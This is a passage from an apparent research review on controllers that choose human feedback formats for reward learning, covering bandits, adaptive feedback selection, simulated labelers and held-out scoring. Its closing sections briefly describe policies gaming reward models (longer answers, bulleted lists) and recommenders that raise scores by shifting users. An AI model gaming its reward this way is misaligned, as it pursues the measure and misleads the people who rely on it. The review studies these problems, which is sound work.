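After each pick, the bandit divides the payoff by the probability of that pick and adds a small multiple of the result to the option's weight. It also shares a little weight among the options, which helps a neglected option recover. With $\epsilon = 0.05$ and three feedback formats, every format would have at least a 1.7% chance of being picked.

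They trained small networks on three sets of tasks and repeated each experiment ten times. In one set, a network had to copy a sequence of random bits several times, with 169 versions covering lengths and numbers of repeats from 1 to 13. Networks that trained only on the hardest version learned nothing. Networks whose tasks were chosen by a complexity signal mastered it about twice as fast as those whose tasks were chosen uniformly at random. Choosing tasks by the fall in loss on the training batch, a fresh batch or the target task was somewhat faster than uniform choice, but using any of three other signals, including the squared size of the gradient, was much slower. In another set, with 20 question-answering tasks, choosing by the fall in training loss clearly beat uniform choice, and choosing by the fall on a fresh batch beat it by a smaller margin. The remaining signals were mostly no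 better than uniform choice.

Graves and colleagues found that the fall in training loss was the most consistent signal for ordinary training, despite its bias. They point out that measuring the fall on a fresh batch replaces the bias with more variance, and that a model early in training can't yet improve on a hard target. But programs generated all their training data, so it contained no mistakes from tired or careless labelers. If human labelers make more mistakes in one format than in another, the bias could easily steer a controller toward the worse format.

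"Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks" reports that choosing tasks uniformly at random was "a surprisingly strong benchmark". It suggests that a network trained on every task still learns mostly from the tasks on which it is improving fastest. A format controller therefore needs to beat a program that picks formats at random, as well as programs that use only one format.

In a labeling project, the controller also has far fewer chances to learn which format works. The networks in these experiments processed hundreds of millions of inputs, while a project might collect a few dozen batches of labels. With the learning rate that Graves and colleagues used, thirty batches that all favored one of three formats would raise its probability from 33% to only about 35%. The controller would need a much higher learning rate, which would make it more sensitive to noise in each measurement.

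### Adaptive feedback selection

Adaptive feedback selection applies the loop to feedback formats. Yashwanthi Anand and Sandhya Saisubramanian of Oregon State University introduced it in the 2024 preprint of *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*. A journal version with three more co-authors and a user study appeared in February 2026. The method is for a robot that knows its task but doesn't know which side effects, such as broken vases, people mind. The robot learns whether each action available in a state has no side effect, a mild one or a severe one, and plans its route using penalties of 0, 5 and 10 respectively.

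The journal version considers six formats. In an approval, a person accepts or rejects an action. In a correction, the person interrupts the robot and shows it an acceptable action. Each also has an annotated form, in which the person says how severe the side effect is. In a ranking, which this report calls a pairwise comparison, the person picks the safer of two actions. In a "demo-action mismatch", the person demonstrates a safe action, and the program marks the robot's choice as unacceptable if it differs.

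In each round, a program divides the possible states into groups with similar features and draws more questions from groups where the latest labels contradicted the model. It puts all of the round's questions in one format, adds the answers to its records, and retrains a random forest, which is a classifier that combines many decision trees. The rule for choosing the format is

$$f^* = \arg\max_f \left[\frac{\psi(f)}{V_f\, C(f)} + \sqrt{\frac{\log t}{n_f + \epsilon}}\,\right].$$

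Here $\psi(f)$ is the probability that the person will answer in format $f$, $C(f)$ is the cost of the format, $t$ is the round, $n_f$ is how often the person has answered in that format, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The second term is the usual bonus for formats with few trials. The remaining quantity is

$$V_f = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\hat p^{\,t}(s) \,\Vert\, \hat q^{\,t}(s)\big),$$

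an average over the $N$ states in the latest round that used the format. $\hat p^{\,t}$ is the distribution of severity labels that the program has collected, and $\hat q^{\,t}$ is the distribution that the classifier predicts after training on them.

The rule as printed favors formats whose labels the model already fits, because $V_f$ measures remaining misfit and is in the denominator. Yet the preprint calls $V_f$ the information gain of a format and describes the rule as choosing the most informative one. The journal version keeps the formula and still describes the rule as exploiting "formats known to provide high information gain".

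The position of $V_f$ can change which format is chosen. Suppose approvals and corrections have the same cost, 2, and the same chance of an answer, 0.8, but the misfit is 0.1 for approvals and 0.5 for corrections. In round 10, after five approvals and four corrections, the printed rule gives approvals a score of 4.7 and corrections 1.6. Moving $V_f$ to the numerator changes the scores to 0.7 and 1.0, which reverses the choice. If the two misfits stayed the same, the exploration bonus would take more than $10^{17}$ rounds to close the gap under the printed rule.

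The printed version, with $V_f$ in the denominator, has the advantage of steering the controller away from formats that produce random labels. In a ranking question, the person has to choose even if both actions are safe or both are unsafe, and the simulated person then picks one at random. The program marks the chosen action as acceptable and the other as unacceptable, which it records as a severe side effect. When both actions are safe, a harmless action therefore gets the maximum penalty. When both have mild side effects, both labels are wrong. No classifier can predict such labels from the features of a state, so the misfit stays high. The printed version therefore makes the controller avoid ranking questions, while putting $V_f$ in the numerator would make it choose them more often. The drawback of the printed version is that it also makes the controller avoid formats whose labels are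 correct but surprising.

The method already computes what it needs for a better signal. To choose states, it compares the new labels with the model's predictions from before the retraining. Subtracting the misfit after retraining from that earlier divergence gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat p^{\,t} \Vert \hat q^{\,t-1}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat p^{\,t} \Vert \hat q^{\,t}) = \sum_l \hat p^{\,t}(l)\,\log\frac{\hat q^{\,t}(l)}{\hat q^{\,t-1}(l)},$$

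where $l$ runs over the three severity labels. This is a fall in training loss, with the bias that Graves and colleagues described, but it would at least distinguish labels that taught the model something from labels it could already predict.

It is unclear whether the experiments used the printed rule. $V_f$ starts at zero, so the rule would divide by zero in the first round. The journal version also gives an example in which the model predicts that all four actions in a state are safe and the person then marks one as severe. The divergence is then infinite, because the model gave the severe label a probability of zero. The code must handle these cases in some way the formulas don't show, and it may also treat $V_f$ differently.

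The journal version also averages the labels over the actions in a state. If the person marks only the first of four actions as severe and the model predicts that only the second is severe, both distributions are 75% safe and 25% severe, and the divergence is zero. The robot also uses this divergence to decide when to stop asking, so in principle it could stop while still wrong about which actions are dangerous.

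### How well it worked

The preprint reports tests in four simulated settings, and the journal version covers the first three. In those three, a robot crosses a city where it can damage grass, walks through a room with vases, or pushes a box through a hazard zone. In the fourth, a chicken crosses a road in the Atari game Freeway, and the feedback comes from recordings of people's play and eye movements.

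The baselines included a robot that learned nothing about side effects and one that knew all the penalties. Two others followed fixed rules: one always used the format that took the person the least effort, and the other used the format the person was most likely to answer. Another baseline followed Ghosal and colleagues (2023), whose method estimates how reliable a person is in each format and picks the format with the highest information gain. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, that study found demonstrations more informative than comparisons when people are highly reliable, and comparisons preferable when they are less so. The last baseline used adaptive feedback selection but asked about randomly chosen states.

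Across the settings, the robot using adaptive feedback selection caused about as few side effects as the best alternative, or fewer, but it took longer routes to do so. In the city, its average cost of reaching the goal was 49, compared with 36 for the robot that ignored side effects and 51 for the one that knew all the penalties, so most of the extra distance was probably necessary to avoid side effects.

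None of these methods combined adaptive feedback selection's way of choosing states with a random choice of format, so the results support the whole system but can't show how much of its success is due to the format rule. This is a serious gap, given Graves and colleagues' results with uniform choice.

The preprint also tested formats in fixed orders, and the best order depended on the setting. In the box-pushing task, asking for demonstrations before corrections led to lower penalties when the budget was small. In the vase task, where some damage was unavoidable, demonstrations worked better after corrections. A designer would struggle to guess the right order in advance, which is a good argument for choosing formats during learning. Crediting each batch to its own format is also a simplification, because how much a demonstration helps depends on whether corrections came first.

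For the user study, Anand and colleagues had 30 people teach a robot arm to deliver a plush toy and a rigid box without hitting fragile objects. Participants first practiced four formats: approvals, corrections, rankings and demo-action mismatches. They rated how likely they were to answer in each format and how much effort it took, so the controller's values for $\psi$ and $C$ came from the people it would be asking. Each participant then taught the robot under four conditions, with these average results:

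| Condition | Side-effect penalty | Workload (1–7) | Perceived competence (1–9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive feedback selection | 3.83 | 2.34 | 7.04 |
| Ghosal and colleagues' method | 5.00 | 2.64 | 6.68 |
| Only demo-action mismatches | 10.50 | 2.56 | 5.88 |
| Adaptive format, random states | 11.55 | 2.26 | 5.88 |

Having several formats available seems to have helped a good deal, since restricting the robot to one format nearly tripled the penalty. Choosing the right states mattered at least as much. The advantage over Ghosal and colleagues' method is less certain, because the gap of 1.17 is about the size of the standard error for adaptive feedback selection (1.21), and the study reports no significance test for the penalties. Adaptive feedback selection didn't have a significantly lower workload than any other condition, and the only significant difference in workload was between the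 version with random states and Ghosal and colleagues' method.

Participants also rated how well the robot's choice of formats matched their own preferences. Adaptive feedback selection averaged 3.79 on a seven-point scale, just below the neutral midpoint of 4, and the conditions didn't differ significantly. Anand and colleagues interpret the ratings as a sign that the method's questions suited people, but the ratings are weak support for that.

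### Bandits that choose something else

Active learning, in which a program selects the examples that people label, used the same loop earlier. A selection strategy may work well on one dataset and badly on another, so a bandit can try several. Baram and colleagues published COMB, an early bandit of this kind, in 2004. Hsu and Lin built another using the EXP4.P algorithm, and report in *Active Learning by Learning* (2015) that it outperformed leading individual strategies and an earlier method for blending them.

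In slides on the method, Lin calls accuracy on a test set the ideal payoff. But people use active learning because labels are scarce, so they can't easily set some aside for a test set. Hsu and Lin instead use importance-weighted accuracy, which scores the model on labels the program has already collected. Those labels aren't a fair sample, because the program was more likely to select some examples than others. To correct for this, each label gets a weight inversely proportional to the probability of its selection.

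Suppose a pool has 900 easy examples, on which the model is right 95% of the time, and 100 hard ones, on which it is right 55% of the time. Its accuracy on the whole pool is 91%. If the program draws half of its questions from the hard examples, the model appears to be right only 75% of the time. Weighting each easy example by 1.8 and each hard one by 0.2 brings the estimate back to 91%.

This could give a format controller a test that needs few resources, if two conditions hold. First, the program must select examples at random with known probabilities, because weights can't correct for examples that had no chance of selection. INQUIRE fails this condition because it always selects the highest-scoring question. Second, the model must not have trained on the labels used to score it, or the test will again have the bias of the training loss. Even if both conditions hold, the weights only correct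 for which examples were selected, not for any difference between how labelers answer ratings and comparisons.

For language models, the closest method is *LASeR* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2024), which uses a bandit to choose between reward models because one may judge stories well and another mathematics. For each batch of prompts, the bandit picks a reward model, which ranks the language model's answers. The language model then trains on pairs drawn from that ranking, and the training loss determines the bandit's reward. The bandit also receives a numerical summary of the prompts, so it can learn to use different reward models for different subjects.

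On reasoning tasks, an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained in this way was on average 1.45 percentage points more accurate than one trained with the single best reward model, and 2.67 points more accurate than one trained on the averaged scores of all of them. On questions about long documents, where the reward models only selected among finished answers, the bandit also beat random choice by about 2.5 points on F1, a standard measure of overlap with the correct answer. Because these gains are on outside benchmarks, they are good evidence that a bandit can make useful choices even with a crude payoff. However, training loss doesn't distinguish a reward model with good judgment from one whose preferences are easy to imitate. LASeR's labels also come from reward models, which, unlike human labelers, answer instantly and don't get tired.

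Miranda and colleagues choose the labeler instead of the feedback format. Their system sends each item to a person or an AI, depending on which should produce the better reward model. It must predict the reward model's performance, which is its measure of progress, before either one labels the item.

None of these systems switches among pairwise comparisons, rankings and ratings, the three common language-model formats. INQUIRE chooses among demonstrations, corrections, preferences and binary verdicts. Adaptive feedback selection includes pairwise comparisons, and its annotated approvals resemble a three-point rating, but it never asks anyone to rank more than two actions. Developers who want a controller for all three formats would have to build it from parts of these systems and handle the different loss scales themselves.

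A meta-learned selection policy could avoid the trial period that these bandits need on each new project. But it would need many complete labeling projects to train on, and few developers could pay people to label the same material repeatedly in different formats, so most of the training would have to use simulated labelers.

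## Evidence that combining formats helps, and what simulated labelers can show

A format controller is only worth building if a reward model learns more from switching between formats than from using the single best one. There is a good theoretical reason to expect this, because different formats leave different parts of the reward function undetermined. The experimental evidence is patchier, and most of it comes from simulated labelers.

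### What each format leaves open

Ratings can supply the absolute level that comparisons and rankings leave out. Suppose the four answers about boiling an egg are worth 2, 1, 0 and −1 in one case, and 5, 4, 3 and 2 in another. With the earlier cut points of −3, −1, 1 and 3, answer D gets a mark of 1 or 2 half the time in the first case and 5% of the time in the second. Comparisons can separate answers that get the same rating.

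The rating determines the level of the rewards only because the cut points are fixed. If the program has to learn the cut points too, adding 3 to every reward and every cut point changes none of the probabilities. The program still learns where each answer stands relative to the labeler's own threshold for a bad mark, which comparisons don't reveal.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves a general version of this argument. If each of two data sources can distinguish between some reward functions that the other can't, combining them leaves less ambiguity than either alone. However, it also finds that most sources seem to have similar ambiguity within a single environment, and suggests collecting feedback in several environments.

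*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) shows these gaps in small grid worlds, where an agent moves from square to square. Demonstrations made the learner confident about rewards along the demonstrated path but left large areas unknown. Comparisons covered more of the grid, but the learner sometimes gave high rewards to squares that agents often passed through on the way to something better. Ratings reliably revealed the goal but little about its surroundings. Stops, in which a person halts the agent, showed which areas were dangerous but gave little guidance on where to go instead. A learner that combined the formats closely recovered the true reward.

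### Comparisons with unlimited and limited labels

One theoretical result seems to make mixing unnecessary. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features and that the labeler never makes a mistake. Each answer then rules out some of the possible weights $w$, because it requires

$$w \cdot \big(\Phi(\text{preferred}) - \Phi(\text{rejected})\big) \ge 0,$$

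where $\Phi$ adds up the features along a path. The paper proves that unlimited comparisons leave a smaller set of possible weights than unlimited demonstrations, corrections or emergency stops.

In the proof, a demonstration shows that one path is at least as good as every other path from the same starting point, and comparisons could establish each of those facts separately. Comparisons therefore rule out everything that the other formats rule out. They can also order two bad paths, or two paths with different starting points. The set is strictly smaller only if at least one of these extra orderings doesn't already follow from the other format's answers, which the paper assumes. The propositions don't cover ratings.

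The result reverses when there are few labels. In a small grid world with two features, five demonstrations narrowed the possible weights more than five answers in any other format, because each demonstration rules out many alternatives at once. Comparisons caught up after 15 to 20 answers, while corrections and stops still left a wide range of weights possible after 20. This agrees with the earlier argument for requesting demonstrations first and comparisons later. The case for mixing formats therefore depends on labels being scarce, as they usually are.

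The paper also proves that even unlimited feedback from one environment can leave the reward ambiguous. Its teaching program therefore chooses a varied set of environments first, then the feedback. On new grid layouts, agents taught this way lost no true reward with any single format, so adding a second format to demonstrations couldn't improve the result. But the program uses its knowledge of the true reward to pick examples, which a format controller can't do.

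### Six simulated types of feedback

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* tests a wider range of feedback in ten simulated environments: six with walking, running or swimming bodies, one with a robot arm, and three with traffic. It covers ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions, which score a group of similar situations and actions, and descriptive preferences, which compare two such groups. For each type, the study used a program to generate about 10,000 pieces of feedback, trained a reward model on them, and trained an agent on that reward model. It repeated this with five sets of feedback.

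Other feedback types matched or beat comparisons across the environments. Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally did best, although demonstrations led in Swimmer, where the agent is a jointed swimming body. In three environments, some feedback types produced agents as good as the experts trained on the true reward. In Swimmer and in Ant, a four-legged walker, agents trained on learned rewards did much worse than agents trained on the true one. With fewer labels, performance dropped relatively little for comparisons and more for ratings and descriptions.

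The results for combinations were mixed. The study averaged the predictions of the six reward models, with and without giving more weight to the more confident ones. The combination matched the best single type in HalfCheetah, a running task, but did no better than the average single type in Walker2d, a walking task. One reason may be corrections, the weakest type in HalfCheetah. In preliminary trials there, corrections worsened the mixtures that included them, while every pair of types without them did better than either type alone. A controller that can drop a poor format could do better than one that uses every format equally.

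The study also found little relation between how closely a reward model matched the true reward and how well the agent performed. In Ant, the agent performed poorly even though the match was close. Agents in Humanoid, a simulated human body, performed nearly as well as experts with a much weaker match. A controller that uses a closer match as its measure of progress could therefore choose a format that leads to worse agents.

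### Mixing formats with the same number of labels

Averaging separate reward models is a crude way to combine formats, because each model may use a different scale. Baur and colleagues instead learn one reward function from all the answers, using a separate response model for each format. On a grid with a cliff, their method scored 100 when it combined comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops, while averaging separate models scored 54.9. A score of 100 means the agent did as well as one trained on the true reward, and 0 means it did no better than a random one.

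The combination scored higher than the best single format, but it also had far more data, which may explain some of the gain. The best single format scored 84 on the cliff grid. On a grid with traps, the combination scored 95 against 78. On the grids, the combination learned from 64 comparisons, 64 ratings, 256 stops and one demonstration, while the comparison-only learner had only the 64 comparisons.

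Baur and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with the same total number of labels for every learner, 64 on the grids and 256 in the lunar lander. These are some of the results:

| Environment | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Ratings | Stops | Demonstrations and ratings | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff grid | 59.0 | 45.4 | 61.6 | 16.9 | 99.1 | 61.9 |
| Sparse grid | 70.0 | 60.7 | 64.7 | 15.0 | 88.2 | 52.9 |
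| Trap grid | 74.5 | 45.0 | 59.2 | 41.7 | 55.5 | 46.3 |
| Lunar lander | 47.5 | 115.7 | 56.6 | 69.3 | 101.4 | 112.4 |

The four-way mixture did much worse than comparisons alone on the trap grid. It also scored lower on the sparse grid, where rewards are rare, but that gap is less certain because the standard errors were 10 points or more. Combining demonstrations with ratings worked very well on the cliff grid but did worse than comparisons on the trap grid. In the lunar lander, no combination beat demonstrations. Almost every learner scored close to 100 in the other two environments, so those results are of little use for judging whether mixing helps.

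These results support choosing formats carefully more than using as many as possible. They also show that choosing well is hard. For each mixture, a search program tried at least 125 settings, including different ways of dividing the labels among formats, and scored them by the agent's true reward. It could have given comparisons most of the labels in the four-way mixture, but evidently found no division that worked as well as comparisons alone. A controller working with people has no true reward to check against and can't rerun the project 125 times. The experiment's label counts also treat a demonstration as equal to a rating, although a demonstration usually takes a person more effort.

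Mixing formats may also protect a learner from unreliable answers. Baur and colleagues made one format much noisier or more biased than the learner assumed. With all four formats available in their original amounts, the learner kept at least 90% of its score when the bad answers were comparisons, ratings or stops, but only 38% on the cliff grid and 50% on the sparse grid when they were demonstrations. Each grid had just one demonstration, but the learner assumed it came from a near-perfect expert and probably gave it too much weight. Extra formats therefore protect the learner less when it is overconfident in the faulty one.

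### People with a slider

*Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) compares a slider with a three-way choice between "A", "B" and "about equal". The slider lets people indicate how strongly they prefer one robot movement to another. If the slider's position is exactly proportional to the difference in reward, up to some maximum, the slider rules out at least as many reward functions as the three-way choice does on the same questions.

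In a driving simulation with 284 runs per method, the slider raised the match between learned and true reward weights (1 is perfect) from 0.77 to 0.86 after 20 questions chosen by information gain. It also raised the match from 0.64 to 0.75 when the program picked questions at random.

Two studies, with 18 and 14 people, then used videos of a robot serving a drink. Each person answered ten questions per method and used the slider to answer ten new test questions. Learners trained on slider answers predicted the test answers significantly better. But this main measure favors the slider, because the learner also picks up how far each person tends to push it.

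When people watched the robot's learned movement and rated how well it fitted their preferences, the ratings didn't differ significantly between formats. People found the three-way choice easier, and sometimes rated it as more expressive, though not significantly so. Wilde and colleagues conclude that the slider improves learning enough to outweigh being slightly harder to use. That conclusion is reasonable given the prediction results, but the studies don't show that people preferred the robot trained with the slider.

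### One reward behind every answer

In a simulation, the designer starts with a reward function and generates the labeler's answers from it. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, a program adds up the true reward of each stretch of behavior. It sorts the totals into ten bands to produce ratings, and picks the higher of two totals to produce comparisons. Demonstrations and corrections come from agents trained on the same reward, and descriptions are averages of it. Baur and colleagues also use one true objective for all formats, as do the simulated tests of INQUIRE and adaptive feedback selection.

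*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states this assumption formally: there is a true reward $R^*$, and the data are a function of it. With noise and several formats, an answer $y$ in format $i$ follows

$$y \sim P_i(y \mid R^*, \beta_i).$$

In simulation, the response model $P_i$ and the rationality coefficient $\beta_i$ can vary by format, but $R^*$ can't. Simulated formats can therefore differ in noise, in the behavior they cover, and in the demonstrator's skill, but not in the values behind the answers. If a person's answers in format $i$ instead follow $R^* + d_i$, where $d_i$ is a shift in what the person values when asked that way, the simulation sets every $d_i$ to zero.

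The shift matters because it changes what a mixture of formats teaches. Suppose a labeler's comparisons imply that answer A is better than B by 1 point, while the same person's ratings imply that B is better by 0.5. In a simple model where every answer is an equally noisy measurement of the gap, a learner that gets a share $p$ of its answers from comparisons will estimate a gap of

$$p \times 1 - (1-p) \times 0.5.$$

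With equal shares, the gap is 0.25 in favor of A. If the controller asks for comparisons only 20% of the time, the gap is 0.2 in favor of B. Collecting more labels won't change this, because the controller's choice of formats determines which answer scores higher. In a simulation with one true reward and correct response models, that choice would only affect how quickly the learner's estimate reached the true gap.

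Simulations are therefore a good way to test efficiency, measured by how many labels a controller needs to recover a known reward. A close match to that reward is also evidence that the controller would capture what human labelers value, but only if people answer every format from the same values.

Studies with people don't always test this. *CRED* (2026) gave participants instructions that defined the correct reward, then measured how well the system recovered it. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) had ten experts compare behaviors in groups or in pairs, and counted their mistakes against the task's true reward. Wilde and colleagues let people choose their own preferences, but had them write these down first to encourage consistent answers. Settling the goal in advance makes sense for measuring learning speed, but it could hide differences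 between formats.

Human judgments can also differ from the simulator's reward. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared simulated behaviors, with the true reward displayed above each one. In some comparisons, most volunteers still preferred the behavior with the lower reward because the higher-reward one looked clumsy or indirect.

Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, collected ratings from eight people, who used 4 to 12 levels. They often gave different ratings to behaviors with similar true rewards, which the simulated raters didn't do. This shows that one reward function with simple noise can leave out part of human judgment, but it doesn't show that the same person's values change between formats.

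Kharyal and colleagues also found that agents trained on human ratings did only slightly worse than agents trained on simulated ones. This is encouraging for using simulations, at least in two simple movement tasks. But they measured performance by the environment's reward, so an agent that moved the way its raters wanted could still have scored lower.

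## What the controller is really maximizing

A controller that works with people has no true reward to check its choices against, only its payoffs. It chooses each feedback format for the next payoff, so over a whole project it pursues the sum of those payoffs.

### Adding up the payoffs

Let $M(\theta)$ be a reward model's score on one fixed held-out set, and let $\theta_t$ be its parameters after batch $t$. If the payoff for a batch is the gain in this score, the total over $T$ batches is

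$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[M(\theta_t)-M(\theta_{t-1})\big] = M(\theta_T)-M(\theta_0).$$

Each payoff is the change in accuracy from one score to the next. When the payoffs are added up, every score between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. For example, if accuracy goes from 60% to 66%, 64%, 71% and finally 75%, the payoffs are 6, −2, 7 and 4. They add up to 15, which is the last score minus the first. The controller can't change the first score, so maximizing the total payoff means maximizing the final score.

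*Learning how to Active Learn* (2017) uses this cancellation deliberately. It trains a program to choose which examples people label, with the aim of maximizing the final held-out score. Because a single reward at the end is hard to trace back to individual choices, the program instead gets a reward after each step equal to the change in score, which leaves the total the same.

If $M$ is accuracy, the controller maximizes agreement with the held-out labels, which particular people gave in a particular format. The labelers' intent affects the total only to the extent that those labels reflect it.

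Some common adjustments break the cancellation. If the controller's payoff is each gain divided by the cost of the batch, a batch that costs 1 and raises the score by 2 points adds 2 to its total, and a batch that costs 10 and lowers the score by 2 points subtracts only 0.2. The controller ends up 1.8 ahead, although the model is no better than before. Subtracting the cost instead avoids this, because the total is then the overall change in score minus the total cost. Graves and colleagues divide each gain by processing time and then rescale it, clipping values beyond the 20th and 80th percentiles of past payoffs, so an enormous payoff counts no more than one at the 80th percentile.

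A bigger problem arises when the controller scores each format only on held-out labels of the same format. Suppose a batch of ratings raises the score on held-out ratings from 60 to 70 but lowers the score on held-out comparisons from 70 to 62. A batch of comparisons then reverses both changes. The controller records a gain of 10 for ratings and 8 for comparisons, even though both scores are back where they started. The controller could repeat this cycle until the budget runs out.

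Scoring each format by how well a model predicts its labels also favors formats with predictable answers. In *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), a study of ratings and comparisons, human labelers rated about 80% of responses above the midpoint of a seven-point scale. A model that always predicted "above the midpoint" would be right about 80% of the time without distinguishing between responses. In comparisons where the responses are in random order, always predicting the first one would be right at most half the time.

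A selection policy meta-learned across many whole projects might learn to seek out predictable answers. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studied a related problem in a toy model of content recommendation, where a recommender can improve its score by changing its users or driving some of them away. Strong meta-learners did improve their scores by shifting the user population. The paper didn't test format controllers, but a controller that chooses the questions on which it is scored has a similar opportunity.

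### A hundred pairs, two formats

Suppose a held-out set contains 100 pairs of responses. Labelers compared the two responses in each pair, and also rated each response separately. In 70 pairs, the response with the higher rating also won the comparison. In the other 30, the two formats favored different responses. One reward model has learned the comparisons perfectly, and another has learned the ratings perfectly:

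| Reward model | Score on comparison labels | Score on rating labels |
|---|---|---|
| Learned comparisons perfectly | 100 | 70 |
| Learned ratings perfectly | 70 | 100 |

A controller measures a 30-point advantage for whichever format its held-out set contains, comparisons or ratings. Both measurements are correct, but neither is evidence about which response the labelers really valued more in the 30 disputed pairs.

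Mixing the labels doesn't solve the problem, because the result then depends on the mix chosen by the person who assembled the test set. If a share $q$ of the held-out labels are comparisons, spread evenly over agreed and disputed pairs, the first model scores $70+30q$ and the second $100-30q$, so comparisons win if $q$ is above one half.

Training a model on the same format as the test gives it an advantage that can also hide large differences in how well models have learned. When the test uses the comparison labels, even the perfect ratings model beats a comparison-trained model only if the comparison-trained model gets fewer than 70 pairs right.

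Bansal and colleagues found this effect, though it was much larger when people compared responses than when they rated them. They trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, using feedback from GPT-3.5-Turbo for both. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 responses from a small language model, and people judged the picks against a stronger model's responses on 553 new instructions. When people compared responses, the comparison-trained model's picks raised the win rate by 11.2 points over a random pick, and the ratings-trained model's picks raised it by 5.3. When people rated responses, the gains were 4.3 points for the comparison-trained model and 5.0 for the ratings-trained model.

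With 553 instructions, each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points. The 5.9-point advantage under comparisons is therefore fairly good evidence of a real difference, but the 0.7-point advantage under ratings could easily be chance. A developer would see a clear winner using comparisons and practically a tie using ratings. The same pattern appeared when GPT-3.5-Turbo was the judge.

*AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making* (2026) reports that changing the scoring protocol shifted AI raters' average scores by between 22 and 46 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the rater. These shifts differed enough that the raters' ranking under one protocol might not hold under the other.

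### Payoffs for confidence

If the payoff is the fall in the learner's uncertainty, the total also collapses to two terms. With $H(b_t)$ for the entropy of the learner's belief after batch $t$,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[H(b_{t-1})-H(b_t)\big] = H(b_0)-H(b_T).$$

The controller pursues a confident final belief, and nothing in the formula depends on whether that belief is correct.

Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, explain when expected information gain is still a good objective. If answers follow the assumed response model, it equals the expected improvement in the learner's forecasts, scored by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the truth. When the model is wrong, the error enters twice, because the learner uses the same model to predict answers and to interpret them. The controller may then choose questions that only look informative.

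A wrong rationality coefficient is one such error. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal et al., 2022) explains why a demonstration loses its advantage when the learner assumes a low rationality coefficient. The learner then expects the person to pick almost at random from all possible behaviors, including many that carry little information. A program that builds a comparison can leave those behaviors out.

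Abdulsamad and colleagues propose raising the probability of each answer to a power $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, so that each answer changes the learner's estimate less. In the egg example, five votes from a tired labeler led the learner to assign 99% probability to the wrong preference. With $\alpha = 0.5$, it would assign 92%. This reduces the error, but the learner still favors the wrong preference, and the designer has to choose $\alpha$ before seeing how people answer.

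### What a simple bandit adds

Even with a fixed held-out set, a bandit may not reach the highest final score. It credits each gain to the latest format, so it undervalues a format that prepares the model to learn from another. Suppose comparisons alone raise accuracy by 2 points, ratings alone don't raise it, and comparisons after ratings raise it by 6. The bandit records 0 for ratings and 6 for comparisons. It will then choose ratings less and less, although 4 of those 6 points depend on ratings coming first.

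The experiments in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* suggest that some feedback formats work better in combination than alone. Approvals needed many samples to teach the robot about side effects, and rankings were less effective than other formats, but both did much better when combined with corrections. A meta-learned selection policy could learn to use such combinations because it learns from the totals of whole projects.

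In Graves and colleagues' copying task, one kind of practice also prepared the model for another. When they chose tasks by a complexity signal, the network first copied short sequences many times, then long sequences a few times, which let it learn the two skills separately. They conclude that progress is best measured locally, on the data just used for training. A format controller that follows this advice gives up the fixed held-out set that makes its total progress meaningful.

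Noise is another difficulty. At 70% accuracy on 200 held-out pairs, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{0.7\times 0.3/200}\approx 0.032,$$

or about 3 points. For the gain from a batch that changes 5% of the predictions, it is about 1.6 points. Suppose three formats are equally good and the controller tries each once. The best measured gain will, on average, exceed the true gain by about 1.3 points. The controller then asks for more of a format that was merely lucky.

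Reusing the same pairs also lets the controller overfit them without training on their labels. If 50 versions of a reward model each have a true accuracy of 70% and make independent mistakes, the best will score about 77% on the 200 pairs. A controller with three formats and a few dozen batches has less room to overfit, since successive versions of a model make many of the same mistakes. The risk grows if developers also use these pairs to decide when to stop and which version to keep.

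### From agreement to values

A controller can meet its objective, with a reward model that fits its training labels and agrees with new ones, even if the model has not learned what the labelers value. This can happen when the model chooses the right response for the wrong reason.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who froze during a presentation and wants comfort. The better reply is sympathetic and happens to use a bulleted list. A generative reward model picks that reply, but its written reasoning is praise for the list. An accuracy test counts this choice as correct, even though a policy trained on such judgments may learn to write lists.

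Two generative reward models had almost the same accuracy on three benchmarks: 74.1% and 74.7%, 87.9% and 88.5%, and 65.2% and 65.1%. Each was then used to train the same eight-billion-parameter language model. Both policies earned steadily more reward during training, but the policy trained with the first reward model kept improving on outside tests, while the other policy's performance collapsed. On the first benchmark, the first reward model gave unsound reasons for 40% of its correct verdicts, and the second did so for 59%.

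This comparison clearly shows that reward models with similar accuracy can produce very different policies. It is weaker evidence that bad reasoning caused the collapse, because the two reward models differ in other ways and an AI judge decided which reasons were sound. Lai and colleagues also trained reward models to give sound reasons, and this improved the resulting policies. But at the larger of two model sizes, this training also raised accuracy on one benchmark from 88.1% to 92.0%, so better reasons may not fully explain the improvement in the policies.

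*Nemotron-Cascade* describes a similar problem in an NVIDIA project. A policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model improved its scores mainly by writing longer answers. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, answer length stayed much more stable. A higher RewardBench score didn't necessarily produce a better policy, and the reward model's weaknesses mattered more than its score.

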